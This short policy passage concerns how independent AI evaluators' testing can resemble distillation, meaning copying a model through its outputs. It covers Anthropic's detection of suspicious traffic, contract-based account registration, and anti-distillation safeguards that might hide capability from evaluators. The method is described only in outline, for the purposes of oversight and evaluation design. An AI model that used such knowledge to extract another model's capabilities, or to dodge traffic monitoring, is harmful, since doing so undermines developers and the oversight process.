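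An honest test can look much like an attempt to copy a model through its outputs. The institute would send about 50,000 similar queries on 25 narrow tasks, a third as many as Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek. Anthropic also looks for users who get Claude to write out its reasoning, which evaluators also do to learn why a model failed. The developer can avoid false alarms by registering the institute's accounts in the access contract. The contract should also cover the test items, since Anthropic shares technical indicators of suspicious traffic with other AI labs, cloud providers and authorities.

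Filters can stop a model from writing an exploit on request, but they can't withdraw a patch or advisory that has already been published. To limit distillation, Anthropic is developing safeguards that would make Claude's answers less useful as training data without making them worse for customers. It has not published any test of whether both are possible. If the altered answers left out reasoning or detail, evaluators could underestimate what the model can do, so they would need a version with this safeguard switched off too.
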